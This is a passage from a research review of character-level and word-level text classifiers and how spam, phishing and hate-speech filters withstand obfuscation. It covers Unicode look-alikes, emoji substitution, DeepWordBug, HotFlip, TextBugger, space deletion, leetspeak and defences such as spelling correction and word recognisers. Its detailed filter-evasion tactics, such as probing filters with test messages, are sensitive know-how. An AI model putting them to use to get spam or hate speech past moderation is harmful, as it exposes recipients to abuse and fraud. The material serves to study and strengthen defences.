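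Weaker evidence came later from Wehrmann, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *A Character-based Convolutional Neural Network for Language-Agnostic Twitter Sentiment Analysis*. They trained a much smaller character network, with a single convolutional layer, to tell positive tweets from negative ones in four languages. They then coloured the text by how strongly each character influenced the result. The colouring highlighted misspelled words, stretched words such as "gooood", and the emoticon ":)". These were selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how altered spelling affected accuracy.

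Their accuracy figures help explain the poor result on AG's News. With about 90,000 training tweets, the small character network was 72.0% accurate, a word-level convolutional network 71.5%, and a deep character network of the 2015 design 69.6%. The 2015 network may therefore struggle with small collections more because of its depth and millions of weights than because it uses characters.

### A deeper network and a shallower one

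In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016) increased the number of convolutional layers from the 2015 network's six to as many as 29. All their detectors were three characters wide, because they reasoned that a stack of narrow detectors can learn how to combine letters into word parts, words and phrases. Each character starts as a learned vector of 16 numbers instead of a one-hot vector. Near its end, the network keeps each detector's eight highest scores, wherever they occur in the text, so the final layers depend less on position than those of the 2015 network.

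The deeper networks did better on all eight collections, without a thesaurus. The error in classifying Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable fell to 4.3%. The improvement stopped somewhere after 29 layers. On Yelp reviews, a 49-layer version had an error of 37.4%, against 35.3% for 29 layers. Its error on the training data was also higher, which means it was harder to train. On AG's News, even the best of these networks had an error of 8.7%, higher than that of the classifier that counts words and phrases.

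Within months, Johnson and Zhang (Tong Zhang, not the Xiang Zhang of the 2015 network) responded in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) with a network that had far fewer layers and worked on words. Its basic version has one layer of detectors, each covering three or five words. Adding a second set of detectors, trained beforehand to predict the neighbouring text from a short passage, gave the lowest error on all eight collections.

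| Collection | Training examples | Best word-counting method (%) | 2015 network, large, no thesaurus (%) | Conneau and colleagues, best (%) | Johnson and Zhang, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 120,000 | 7.64 | 12.82 | 8.67 | 6.57 |
| Sogou News (romanised Chinese) | 450,000 | 2.81 | 4.88 | 3.18 | 1.89 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| Yelp, favourable or not | 560,000 | 4.36 | 5.89 | 4.28 | 2.90 |
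| Yelp, number of stars | 650,000 | 40.14 | 39.62 | 35.28 | 32.39 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 1,400,000 | 28.96 | 29.55 | 26.57 | 24.85 |
| Amazon, number of stars | 3,000,000 | 44.74 | 41.31 | 37.00 | 36.24 |
| Amazon, favourable or not | 3,600,000 | 7.98 | 5.51 | 4.28 | 3.79 |

The word network also classified the 50,000 Yelp test reviews faster, taking 72 seconds, or 6 seconds in its basic version, while the 29-layer character network took 700 seconds on the same type of graphics card. The character network is slower because a text has about five times as many characters as words, and because a computer has to work through the layers one after another. However, the word network needs more storage, with 45 to 184 million weights compared with 4.6 million for the character network.

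Johnson and Zhang did not consider this a rigorous comparison. They copied the character network's error rates from Conneau and colleagues, who had cut or padded every text to 1,014 characters, and they did not know how much that had affected the results. The limit could matter for Sogou, where the average text has 2,709 characters, but it can hardly explain the result on AG's News, where the average is 219 and the word network still had a clearly lower error rate.

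The word network's handling of unfamiliar words matters more for disguised spam. Its basic vocabulary contains the 30,000 most frequent words, and it replaces every other word with a vector of zeros. Those 30,000 words cover about 98% of the text in the larger Amazon collection, although that collection contains 1.3 million different words. Losing a reviewer's occasional typo makes little difference to the classification, but a spammer who writes "v1agra" deliberately makes the network lose the most incriminating word in the message. The comparison shows that a classifier of ordinary text doesn't need to work from characters, but it doesn't show which network would do better on spam, because nobody had altered the test texts.

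Simple character n-grams, the method of the 2006 filters, also held up well against the neural networks. Zhang and LeCun (2017), in *Which Encoding is the Best for Text Classification*, compared 473 models on text in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The most consistently accurate was fastText, a small classifier, using runs of up to five characters. It took about 10 seconds to train on a million examples, while the best convolutional network took over an hour and a half. Wood-Doughty, Andrews and Dredze (2018), in *Convolutions Are All You Need (For Classifying Character Sequences)*, found that character n-grams beat their neural networks on four of five sets of short texts. They thought this might be because a run of five characters is close to a word, while a network has to learn to pick the word out of its surroundings.

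### Characters outside the alphabet

The 2015 network cannot distinguish most Unicode characters from a space. If a spammer writes "viagra" with a Cyrillic "а", the network encodes that letter as seventy zeros, just as it encodes a space. One such letter lowers the hand-made detector's score by only one point, the same as the digit in "v1agra". But the network encodes a word made entirely of look-alikes from other alphabets as a run of spaces, although a person can read it easily.

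An emoji in place of a word has the same effect. "Buy 💊 now" reaches the first layer as "buy", three blanks and "now". A detector could respond to the unusually wide gap, but the grid is the same for a pill, a money bag or a heart. The remark by Zhang and colleagues about emoticons does not extend to emojis, because emoticons are made of characters in the alphabet, such as the colon and bracket.

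How a network handles characters outside its alphabet affects which disguises work. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) describes a network that uses the same 70 characters but deletes all others, whereas the original network leaves a gap in their place. Deletion repairs a word split by an invisible character, because "pass" and "word" join up again. But it harms a word containing a Cyrillic letter, because the remaining letters close up and shift. If the second letter of "viagra" is Cyrillic, deletion leaves "vagra", which scores only 4 on the hand-made detector and produces no output.

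Conneau and colleagues added an entry for unknown characters to their list, so the network can distinguish a pill emoji from a space. It still can't distinguish the pill emoji, the heart emoji and the Cyrillic "а" from one another, because all three share that entry. Word-based models have the same problem with words that they replace with an unknown token.

A larger alphabet solves more of the problem. Zhang and LeCun included all 65,536 code points up to FFFF (in hexadecimal). One-hot vectors of that length would take far too much memory, so they gave each character a learned vector of 256 numbers. This alphabet includes the Cyrillic "а" (0430) but not the pill emoji (1F48A) or most other emojis, which also lie above FFFF. The alternative is to include only characters that are common enough in the training text. Wood-Doughty and colleagues did this for tweets in 43 languages, keeping the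 1,365 characters that appeared at least ten times. Such a list would include emojis that were popular during training, but a spammer can always pick a rarer one.

Byte input needs no such list. In UTF-8, the pill emoji is the four bytes F0 9F 92 8A, and the network can take in any other emoji the same way, including those that Unicode adds after training.

| Input | Pill emoji | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
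| 70-character alphabet | Zeros, like a space | Zeros, like a space |
| Alphabet with an "unknown" entry | The "unknown" vector | The same "unknown" vector |
| 65,536 code points | No entry of its own | Its own vector |
| UTF-8 bytes | F0 9F 92 8A | D0 B0 |

The pill emoji shares its first three bytes with the syringe (F0 9F 92 89) and the money bag (F0 9F 92 B0), so only the fourth byte identifies it. The first-layer detectors in Zhang and LeCun's byte network are three bytes wide, too narrow to cover all four bytes, but a second-layer detector spans five and can. The network still needs training messages in which the pill appears in spam, because the bytes don't encode what the picture means.

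Bytes also make a single look-alike more disruptive. The Cyrillic "а" takes two bytes, so it shifts the rest of the word by one place, as an inserted letter does. If it replaces the first "a" in "viagra", the hand-made detector scores 3 instead of 5. But the network can learn that the bytes D0 B0 between Latin letters are suspicious, which it can't do when the letter becomes a blank.

On ordinary text, neither method reduces accuracy much. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained the same kind of convolutional network to identify the language of a tweet, and it was right 85.1% of the time with a set of 1,365 characters and 85.0% with bytes. The average tweet was 69 characters, or 118 bytes, long. The difference would be much smaller for English, because its letters take one byte each. In Zhang and LeCun's comparison, the byte-level network was the most reliable convolutional network across languages.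 Its error in classifying Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable was 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for the 2015 network, but the two differ in design and training as well as input.

Zhang and LeCun also tried giving the network a 16-by-16-pixel picture of each character. This was meant for Chinese, where parts of a character can carry meaning. It might also help with look-alikes, since the Latin and Cyrillic "a" would produce nearly the same picture, but they did not test that. The method was slow, taking almost 38 hours per million examples, and its error on the Amazon task was 8.5%. It also covered only code points up to FFFF, so it had no picture for the pill emoji either.

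RETVec, the character encoder in Gmail's spam filter, avoids a long alphabet by writing each code point as a binary number. The phishing detectors in *Every Character Counts* (2025) still use a fixed alphabet of 95 characters.

### Experiments with emojis

Nobody appears to have tested the 2015 network, or a closely related model, on spam in which emojis replace words. The most similar experiments used other tasks.

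Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2018), in *IIIDYT at IEST 2018*, built a system to guess which of six emotions a word missing from a tweet had expressed. It used ELMo, a language model that builds a vector for each word from its characters with convolutional networks. Removing all emojis from the training tweets lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 68.4%, a small change from a single training run and about the same as the effect of shrinking one of the network's layers. Removing individual emojis from the test tweets that contained them had larger effects. Accuracy fell from 94% to 82% on the 163 tweets with the medical mask face, and from 85% to 72% on those with the angry face. The drops would hardly have been so large if the classifier had received these emojis as blanks, so this character-based system did use them. In these tweets, though, the emojis accompanied the words, whereas a spammer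 would use them to replace the words that a filter looks for.

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested emoji replacement in hate speech, using sentences that attacked a group by name and putting an emoji in place of the name. Perspective, a moderation tool from the Google unit Jigsaw, caught 98% of the sentences with the written name and 14% of those with the emoji. A neural model that had seen few emojis in training caught 33% of the emoji versions, and retraining it with about 2,000 emoji examples raised this to 83%. On a separate set of emoji sentences, its F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.77, but people had written many of these sentences to fool the original model, which lowered its first score. These were not character-level networks, but the experiment shows how much detection depends on training examples once a model can tell emojis apart. *Are Emojis Predictable?* (2017)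 includes a character-based model but is less relevant, because the task was to guess an emoji that the researchers had removed from the text.

A later version of Perspective takes bytes as input. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, argued that fixed vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and obfuscation. Their model groups neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four and learns which block sizes to rely on at each point in the text. They trained and tested it on the sentences from *Hatemoji*, among other collections, and separately on comments with obfuscated words. In every setting it matched or beat strong models that use word pieces. This is the closest thing to a direct test of byte input on emojis, but the model is a transformer, a much larger kind of network, and was first trained on billions of online comments. A small convolutional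 network might learn much less from the four bytes that encode an emoji.

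## DeepWordBug: choosing which letters to change

Bratko and colleagues tested their compression filters by replacing characters at random, without targeting the words the filters relied on. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated the search for those words in a program called DeepWordBug and tested it on spam and seven other datasets. DeepWordBug is a black-box attack, meaning it uses only the model's outputs and needs no access to its weights.

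### Score the words, then misspell them

The program starts by measuring how much each word contributes to the model's answer. One of its four measures, Replace-1, puts the unknown token in place of a word and records how far the model's score *F* drops:

$$\text{R1S}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_1,\dots,\text{UNK},\dots,x_n)$$

Another, the temporal tail score, compares the end of the text with and without the word:

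$$\text{TTS}(x_i)=F(x_i,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

Suppose a filter gives "thousands today" a spam score of 0.8 and "today" alone 0.3. The difference, 0.5, is the tail score of "thousands". The temporal head score is the same kind of difference, but between the text up to and including the word and the text before it. The combined score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text.

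The program then misspells the highest-scoring word, moves on to the next, and continues until it has used up a fixed number of edits. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Taem" for "Team"), substitute a letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). The limit in the main experiments was an edit distance of 30, which counts each inserted, deleted or substituted character as one and a swap as two. The published algorithm doesn't check between edits whether the model's output has changed, so it may make more edits than it needs.

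The type of misspelling hardly matters against a word-level model, because almost any misspelled word becomes the unknown token. Enlarging the vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference. Against a character-level model, DeepWordBug scores single characters instead of words and replaces the important ones with spaces, which turns "reform" into "ref rm".

### Results on Enron mail

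Gao and colleagues attacked two models, the 2015 character network and an LSTM that read in both directions. An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The spam came from the Enron collection of 33,716 emails, of which they kept 6,744 for testing.

| How the attack chose what to change | Accuracy of word-level LSTM (%) | Accuracy of character network (%) |
|---|---|---|
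| No changes | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| At random | 67.8 | 85.5 |
| By gradient, with access to the model | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Replace-1 score | 39.1 | 76.4 |
| Temporal head score | 56.3 | 85.1 |
| Temporal tail score | 25.8 | 78.7 |
| Combined score | 48.1 | 75.4 |

DeepWordBug lowered the LSTM's accuracy by up to 71 percentage points and the character network's by up to 20. The attack was limited to 30 edits against either model, but one wrong letter removes a whole word from the LSTM's input and only a single character from the character network's. Thirty edits affect about 16% of the words in an average Enron email, or 4% of the characters. The character network's advantage was smaller on AG's News, where its accuracy fell to 30.8% and the LSTM's to 21.3%.

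The Enron figures overstate the attack's value to a spammer because they also count legitimate mail misclassified as spam, which doesn't help the spammer. About 70% of the unknown tokens in the Enron collection occur in spam, so a misspelling makes the LSTM more likely to label a message as spam. Gao and colleagues concluded that their attack works better on legitimate messages. The same bias probably explains why random misspellings lowered the LSTM's score by 29 points on Enron mail and by no more than 8 on any other collection. Graham's argument that misspellings are evidence of spam therefore holds to some extent for a neural network too.

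Gao and colleagues did not report how much spam got through. Still, if half the test emails were spam, an accuracy of 25.8% means the LSTM missed at least 48% of the spam, even if it also misclassified every legitimate message. In one refinancing offer, changing "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands" lowered the spam score from 1.00 to 0.14. The sender had already split "refinance" into "ref inance", and the LSTM's vocabulary did not include "inance".

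Setting aside low-confidence messages would not protect a filter from these attacks. On Enron mail, 90% of the successful alterations made the LSTM give the wrong answer with a confidence above 0.9.

The altered texts also lowered the accuracy of models that the program had never queried, from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. But these models were all word-level LSTMs that differed only in reading direction and word vectors, and they shared a vulnerability to unknown words. Gao and colleagues did not test texts made for a word-level model on a character-level one.

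Adversarial training recovered part of the lost accuracy. After ten rounds of training on 20,000 altered texts and their originals, accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell slightly. An off-the-shelf spelling corrector did at least as well against simple edits. On news articles with one letter substituted in each chosen word, it raised the LSTM's accuracy from 12% to 75%. When the attack deleted two letters from each word, the corrector raised accuracy only from 14% to 34%.

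### How a character network goes wrong

The 2015 network has no unknown token to exploit, so the attack must work in some other way. To see how, suppose a classifier has the hand-made "viagra" detector from the previous section and a similar one for "niagra". Its spam score is the first detector's output minus the second's, and a positive score means spam.

| Text | "viagra" detector | "niagra" detector | Spam score |
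|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| v1agra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| niagra | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Changing "i" to "1" weakens both detectors equally and leaves the spam score where it was. Changing "v" to "n" weakens one and strengthens the other, so the message passes as legitimate. Both are single-letter edits. (The reader may now think the message is about waterfalls, which is why these attacks need some limit on what they change.)

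Nobody could find such letters by eye in a network with 1,024 detectors in each layer. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, calculated them. HotFlip is a white-box attack, so the attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradients, which give the rate at which the model's error *J* changes with each number in the input. Replacing character *a* with *b* changes one entry of a one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. For the *j*-th character of the *i*-th word, the estimated increase in error is:

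$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

For the invented classifier's spam score, the same subtraction gives −2 for changing "v" to "n" and 0 for changing "i" to "1", as in the table. In a real network the result is only an approximation, but a single backward pass computes it for every possible replacement. Testing each replacement separately would take about 70,000 queries for a message of 1,014 characters and an alphabet of 70. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step and extends them.

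Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that builds word vectors from characters and passes them to an LSTM. They trained it on AG's News and allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters in an article. For more than 90% of the articles, the attack made the network give a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. Changing only "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto switched its label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". People sorted the altered articles correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

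Ebrahimi and colleagues examined the network's word vectors and found that "loral", altered from "local", was closest to "moral" and "coral", while "pas!t" was closest to "pasturing" and "pasture". A word-level model would have treated both altered words as unknown, whereas the character-level model treated them as other words, which can be worse. They argued that this makes character-level models more likely to make errors after small changes, but they had picked these examples to illustrate the problem and did not compare the two types of model under the same attack.

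In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked the 2015 network, trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Changing "film" to "flim" in an entry about a comedy changed its classification from "Film", with 99.6% confidence, to "Company", with 99.0%. The gradients for the two changed letters pointed the same way. Liang and colleagues could also find important words without gradients, by replacing each word with the same number of spaces and recording the drop in confidence. They kept the length constant because the network is sensitive to the position of the text.

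"Flim" was an unusually easy case, the only one of the 26 attacks listed by Liang and colleagues that succeeded by misspelling alone. Most of the others inserted phrases typical of the target category, an average of 2.5 per text. This is closer to the padding that Wittel and Wu tested than to obfuscation. Liang and colleagues also criticised DeepWordBug for relying on typos, because too many typos make a text useless. Some of Gao and colleagues' own examples support this, such as a business email that ended up containing "ststem tp hte caethage".

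### Chosen edits and random edits

Random edits reduce accuracy far less than chosen ones. Across Gao and colleagues' eight collections, 30 random edits reduced the LSTM's accuracy by an average of 7% of its original value and the character network's by 11%. With edits chosen by the best scoring method for each model, the reductions were 68% and 49%.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reported an even wider gap. Changing a random 10% of the words in film reviews and online comments fooled its three models at most 2.7% of the time. The TextBugger attack, which chose words by gradient and changed between 4% and 11% of them, succeeded 80% to 95% of the time.

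DeepWordBug picks its edit at random, while TextBugger tests several on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It tries inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with a related one. In black-box tests on film reviews, TextBugger fooled Amazon's commercial sentiment service 100% of the time, compared with 68% for DeepWordBug, and Google's 70% of the time, compared with 44%.

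A filter that copes well with random typing errors may still be easy to fool with deliberately chosen changes. HotFlip succeeded against 98.2% of articles before any adversarial training. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the network on random character changes, the rate fell only to 95.6%. Training on HotFlip's own changes lowered it to 69.3%, and the network also made fewer errors on unaltered articles.

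Real spam probably falls between the two. A spammer can guess without gradients that "viagra" suggests spam, but can't easily guess that a filter also relies on "news".

### What a spammer lacks, and what a spammer has

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the black-box method of Liang and colleagues all need a confidence score after every query, but a sender can usually learn only whether a mail filter let the message into the inbox. Liang and colleagues also used the target's training data, spent 107 hours finding the phrases typical of each category, and then took about 15 minutes to craft each text.

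Even services that return scores may give too little information. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested two commercial spam checkers that return only whole numbers, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 6. Strict query limits also kept the researchers from running repeated tests on their whole collection. A mobile network may also block a phone number because of its reputation or the volume it sends, whatever the text says. The researchers used a new SIM card to keep those controls from affecting their results.

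An attacker can avoid the query limits by altering texts until they fool the attacker's own model, then sending them to the real one. Li and colleagues tried this with film reviews, and the altered texts fooled other models and commercial services between 14.5% and 39.5% of the time.

A success rate of 20% is poor for a researcher, but it would get 200,000 messages delivered for a spammer who sends a million. Spammers can also open accounts with the large email providers, send themselves a few hundred versions of a message, and mass-mail the ones that arrive. Salman and colleagues did much the same on a small scale when they sent texts to their own phones and noted which ones the apps flagged. Sending test messages is slower than reading a confidence score, but it tests the whole filter, including the parts that examine the sender and the links. A version that works stays useful until the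 filter learns it, so one success can make up for many failures.

Spammers also have more freedom in what they change, since they can make more than 30 edits and alter the rest of the message. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Meta and Norton, conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, unlike the algorithms in research papers.

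### Use in current tests

DeepWordBug and TextBugger are now standard tests of robustness, mainly because TextAttack, a free software library, includes ready-made versions of both. The evaluations of RETVec and of the small phishing detectors in *Every Character Counts* both use DeepWordBug.

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) used the TextAttack version of DeepWordBug to alter 498 phishing emails and test five simple classifiers. Each classifier averaged the vectors of the words in an email and skipped any word it did not know, so a misspelling effectively deleted the word. DeepWordBug succeeded on 21% to 97% of the emails that a classifier had originally caught, using an average of 71 to 137 queries per email.

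The researchers then added a spelling corrector and a program that separates joined words. With both, a logistic regression classifier caught 406 of the 431 emails that had fooled it. But DeepWordBug had chosen its edits without the corrector, so an attacker who could test against the repaired filter might do better.

DeepWordBug still affects newer language models, but less severely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) studied how well models judge long answers to questions. In its tests, DeepWordBug changed the output of a classifier built on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, in 25% of cases. The same altered texts reduced the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge by roughly a tenth.

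Salman and colleagues adapted TextAttack to imitate real spam more closely. Their version alters only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, changes at most one character in each, and leaves links and phone numbers intact so that the message still serves its purpose. Adversarial training on some of these edits protected their models almost completely against other edits of the same kind, but much less against homoglyphs.

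## Two studies that disagree on whether character-level models are harder to fool

DeepWordBug did more damage to a word-level model than to a character-level one, but HotFlip fooled a character-level network with a few edits. Two studies compared these kinds of model more directly and reached opposite conclusions. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, attacked seven hate-speech detectors and concluded that reading characters instead of words gave the best protection. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked classifiers of film reviews and found character-level models more vulnerable than word-level ones. Neither group tested spam, but both had spammers in mind as an example of people who alter text to get past a filter.

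### Six automatic attacks on hate-speech detectors

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research. Five took words as input, and two took character n-grams of one to five characters. One of the character-level detectors was a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each n-gram much as the Tufts filter did. The other was a small neural network on the same n-grams. Neither was a convolutional network like the one from 2015. Three of the word-level detectors combined a convolutional network with a GRU, a relative of the LSTM.

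In each test, a program alters every hateful text by a fixed rule, without querying the model, and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. The typo attack swaps two letters inside a word, preferably near the middle, where errors disrupt reading least. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits that resemble them. Another attack splits words at a random point, and another deletes every space. The last two append 10 to 50 words, drawn from the most common English words or from the harmless texts in the training data.

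The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. The attacks don't change harmless texts, so a lower score means the detector missed more hate speech.

| Detector and its training data | No attack | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words appended | Harmless words appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression (Wikipedia comments) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
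| Characters, small neural network (Wikipedia comments) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Words, CNN and GRU (hateful tweets) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Words, CNN and GRU (racist or sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Words, CNN and GRU (tweets against refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
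| Words, LSTM (racist or sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Words, logistic regression (tweets in three classes) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Deleting the spaces defeated every word-level detector because the whole text became one unknown token. The character-level detectors lost only the n-grams that contain a space. Those n-grams mattered a good deal, probably because they mark where words begin and end, but both detectors kept more than two thirds of their score. Leetspeak gave a similar contrast. Appended words, however, hurt the character-level detectors more than any other attack did, which makes sense because they don't change the spelling of the original text.

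The comparison is flawed because both character-level detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while all the word-level ones were trained on tweets, which averaged 20. Gröndahl and colleagues trained the two-class designs on one another's data and found that they performed about equally well, but did not repeat the attacks on those versions. The training data clearly made a difference, since the same word-level network kept more than half its score under added spaces when trained on racist and sexist tweets, but almost none of it when trained on tweets against refugees and Muslims. Still, leetspeak and deleted spaces ruined the word-level detectors on all four sets of tweets, so the data can hardly explain the whole gap.

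The attack that the paper is named after deletes the spaces and adds the word "love". Every word-level detector then scored 0.01 or less, because "love" was the only word it could recognise. The character-level detectors scored 0.52 and 0.55, barely lower than when only the spaces were deleted.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tried this on Google's Perspective, using nine insulting sentences from an earlier attack. Perspective had originally given the sentences toxicity scores between 0.88 and 0.99. The altered versions scored between 0.15 and 0.37, all below 0.40, Perspective's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". The earlier attack's hand-made misspellings had become much less effective, so Google had evidently improved the system since then. The byte-level model of Lees and colleagues came later, in December 2021, and at first served only ten newly added languages. Perspective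 will close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Adversarial training restored some of the lost performance. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled the training data by adding an altered copy of each text. This worked best against leetspeak, where a word always changes in the same way, and some word-level detectors finished slightly above their original scores. After training on typos, all seven detectors came within 0.09 of their original scores. Adversarial training did not help word-level detectors when the spaces were removed, because a comment without spaces becomes a single "word" that will probably never occur again.

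Character-level detectors can handle changed spacing more simply, by deleting all spaces from both the training texts and the incoming ones. This lowered F1 by at most 0.03. For word-level models, a program that guesses where the words begin and end can put the spaces back, though Gröndahl and colleagues thought these models had no equivalent remedy. In *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022), restoring the spaces cut the drop in accuracy caused by the "love" attack from 64 points to 33.

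### One edit, found by trying them all

Pruthi and colleagues gave their attacker much less room to change the text but unlimited attempts. It could make one or two edits per sentence, each swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, or edit very common words or words shorter than four letters. The attacker tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's answer. If none did, it could keep the edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most and look for a second. People who read 50 of the successfully altered reviews found that 48 still expressed the original opinion.

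The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Three were LSTMs that differed only in how they represented each word. One looked the word up in a vocabulary, one processed its letters with a smaller LSTM, and one did both. The fourth classifier was BERT, which uses word pieces.

| Input | Accuracy with no attack (%) | After one edit (%) | After two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
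| Characters only | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

An accuracy of 14% is far worse than guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because the attacker knows the right answer and looks for an edit that makes the model give a wrong one. One edit lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points for the word-level model, 37.7 for the character-level model and 44.5 for BERT.

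The character-level model was a weak classifier even before any edits. The collection had only 8,544 reviews, and the character network of 2015 needed millions of examples to overtake simpler methods. A model with low confidence on many sentences is also easier to fool. Adding characters to the word-level model is a fairer test, because the combined model started out about as accurate as the one that used words alone. It lost 23.9 points after one edit, 3.3 more than the word-only model. Adding characters did make the model more vulnerable, but by much less than the second row of the table suggests.

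### Counting the inputs an attacker can reach

Pruthi and colleagues explained the difference by how many distinct inputs an attacker can produce. They called this sensitivity. Let *s* be a sentence and *s′₁* to *s′ₙ* its possible altered versions. *W* is any program that corrects the text beforehand, and *V* turns the result into the numbers that the classifier receives. Sensitivity is the number of different results divided by the number of altered versions, averaged over sentences:

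$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

The symbol #ᵤ means "count the unique ones". Suppose an attacker can misspell "beautiful" in ten ways, none of them in the vocabulary, and there is no correction program. A word-level model replaces all ten with UNK, so it receives the same sentence ten times and its sensitivity is 1/10. A character-level model receives ten different sentences, so its sensitivity is 10/10. If the word-level model gives the right answer for the sentence with UNK, none of the ten misspellings will fool it. The attacker has ten chances to find a mistake in the character-level model.

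The results for each kind of edit fit this explanation. An attacker can swap two neighbouring letters inside "beautiful" in six ways, but can insert a letter in about 200. Swaps lowered the word-level model's score by 14.9 points and the character-level model's by 16.7. Insertions lowered them by 19.2 and 36.5 points respectively. The character-level model was much easier to fool only when the attacker had many edits to choose from.

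Sensitivity is a ratio, so it can mislead when used to compare different kinds of edit. In one test with a correction program in front of the character-level model, sensitivity was 39.6% for swaps and 19.2% for insertions, yet insertions did more harm. If a word allows 200 insertions but only six swaps, a fifth of the insertions is still far more inputs than two fifths of the swaps. A distinct input also isn't necessarily harmful, since a good character-level model may classify all ten misspellings correctly.

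### Recognising the word before classifying it

Pruthi and colleagues proposed defending the classifier with a separate network that predicts the intended words and passes them on. It builds on the semi-character network of Sakaguchi and colleagues, who took the idea from experiments on how people read jumbled words. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, without their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. An LSTM processes the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. The researchers trained the network to recover the original text of film reviews that they had misspelled at random.

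This recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and output UNK for anything else. The researchers tried replacing UNK with the original spelling, with a neutral word ("a"), or with the output of a second recogniser, which had a vocabulary of 78,470 words from a larger collection of reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy against a single edit.

| Defence for BERT | No attack (%) | Swap (%) | Drop (%) | Add (%) | Any of the four kinds (%) |
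|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 75.0 |

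With the neutral word, swaps had no effect because the attacker could only rearrange letters inside a word, and the recogniser ignores their order. Adversarial training helped very little because BERT learned to handle the misspellings it was trained on but not misspellings of other words.

The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. Using the second recogniser left 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% when using the neutral word. But it also gave an attacker more ways to change the output, with a sensitivity of 14.7% compared with 11.3% for the neutral version.

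The recogniser also removed most of the gap between the word-level and character-level models. When the neutral version corrected the text first, one edit lowered the word-level model's score by 16.9 points and the character-level model's by 15.5. Both models received much the same corrected text, so the attacker could no longer exploit the character-level model's finer input. This is probably the study's best evidence that sensitivity, rather than some other weakness, caused the gap.

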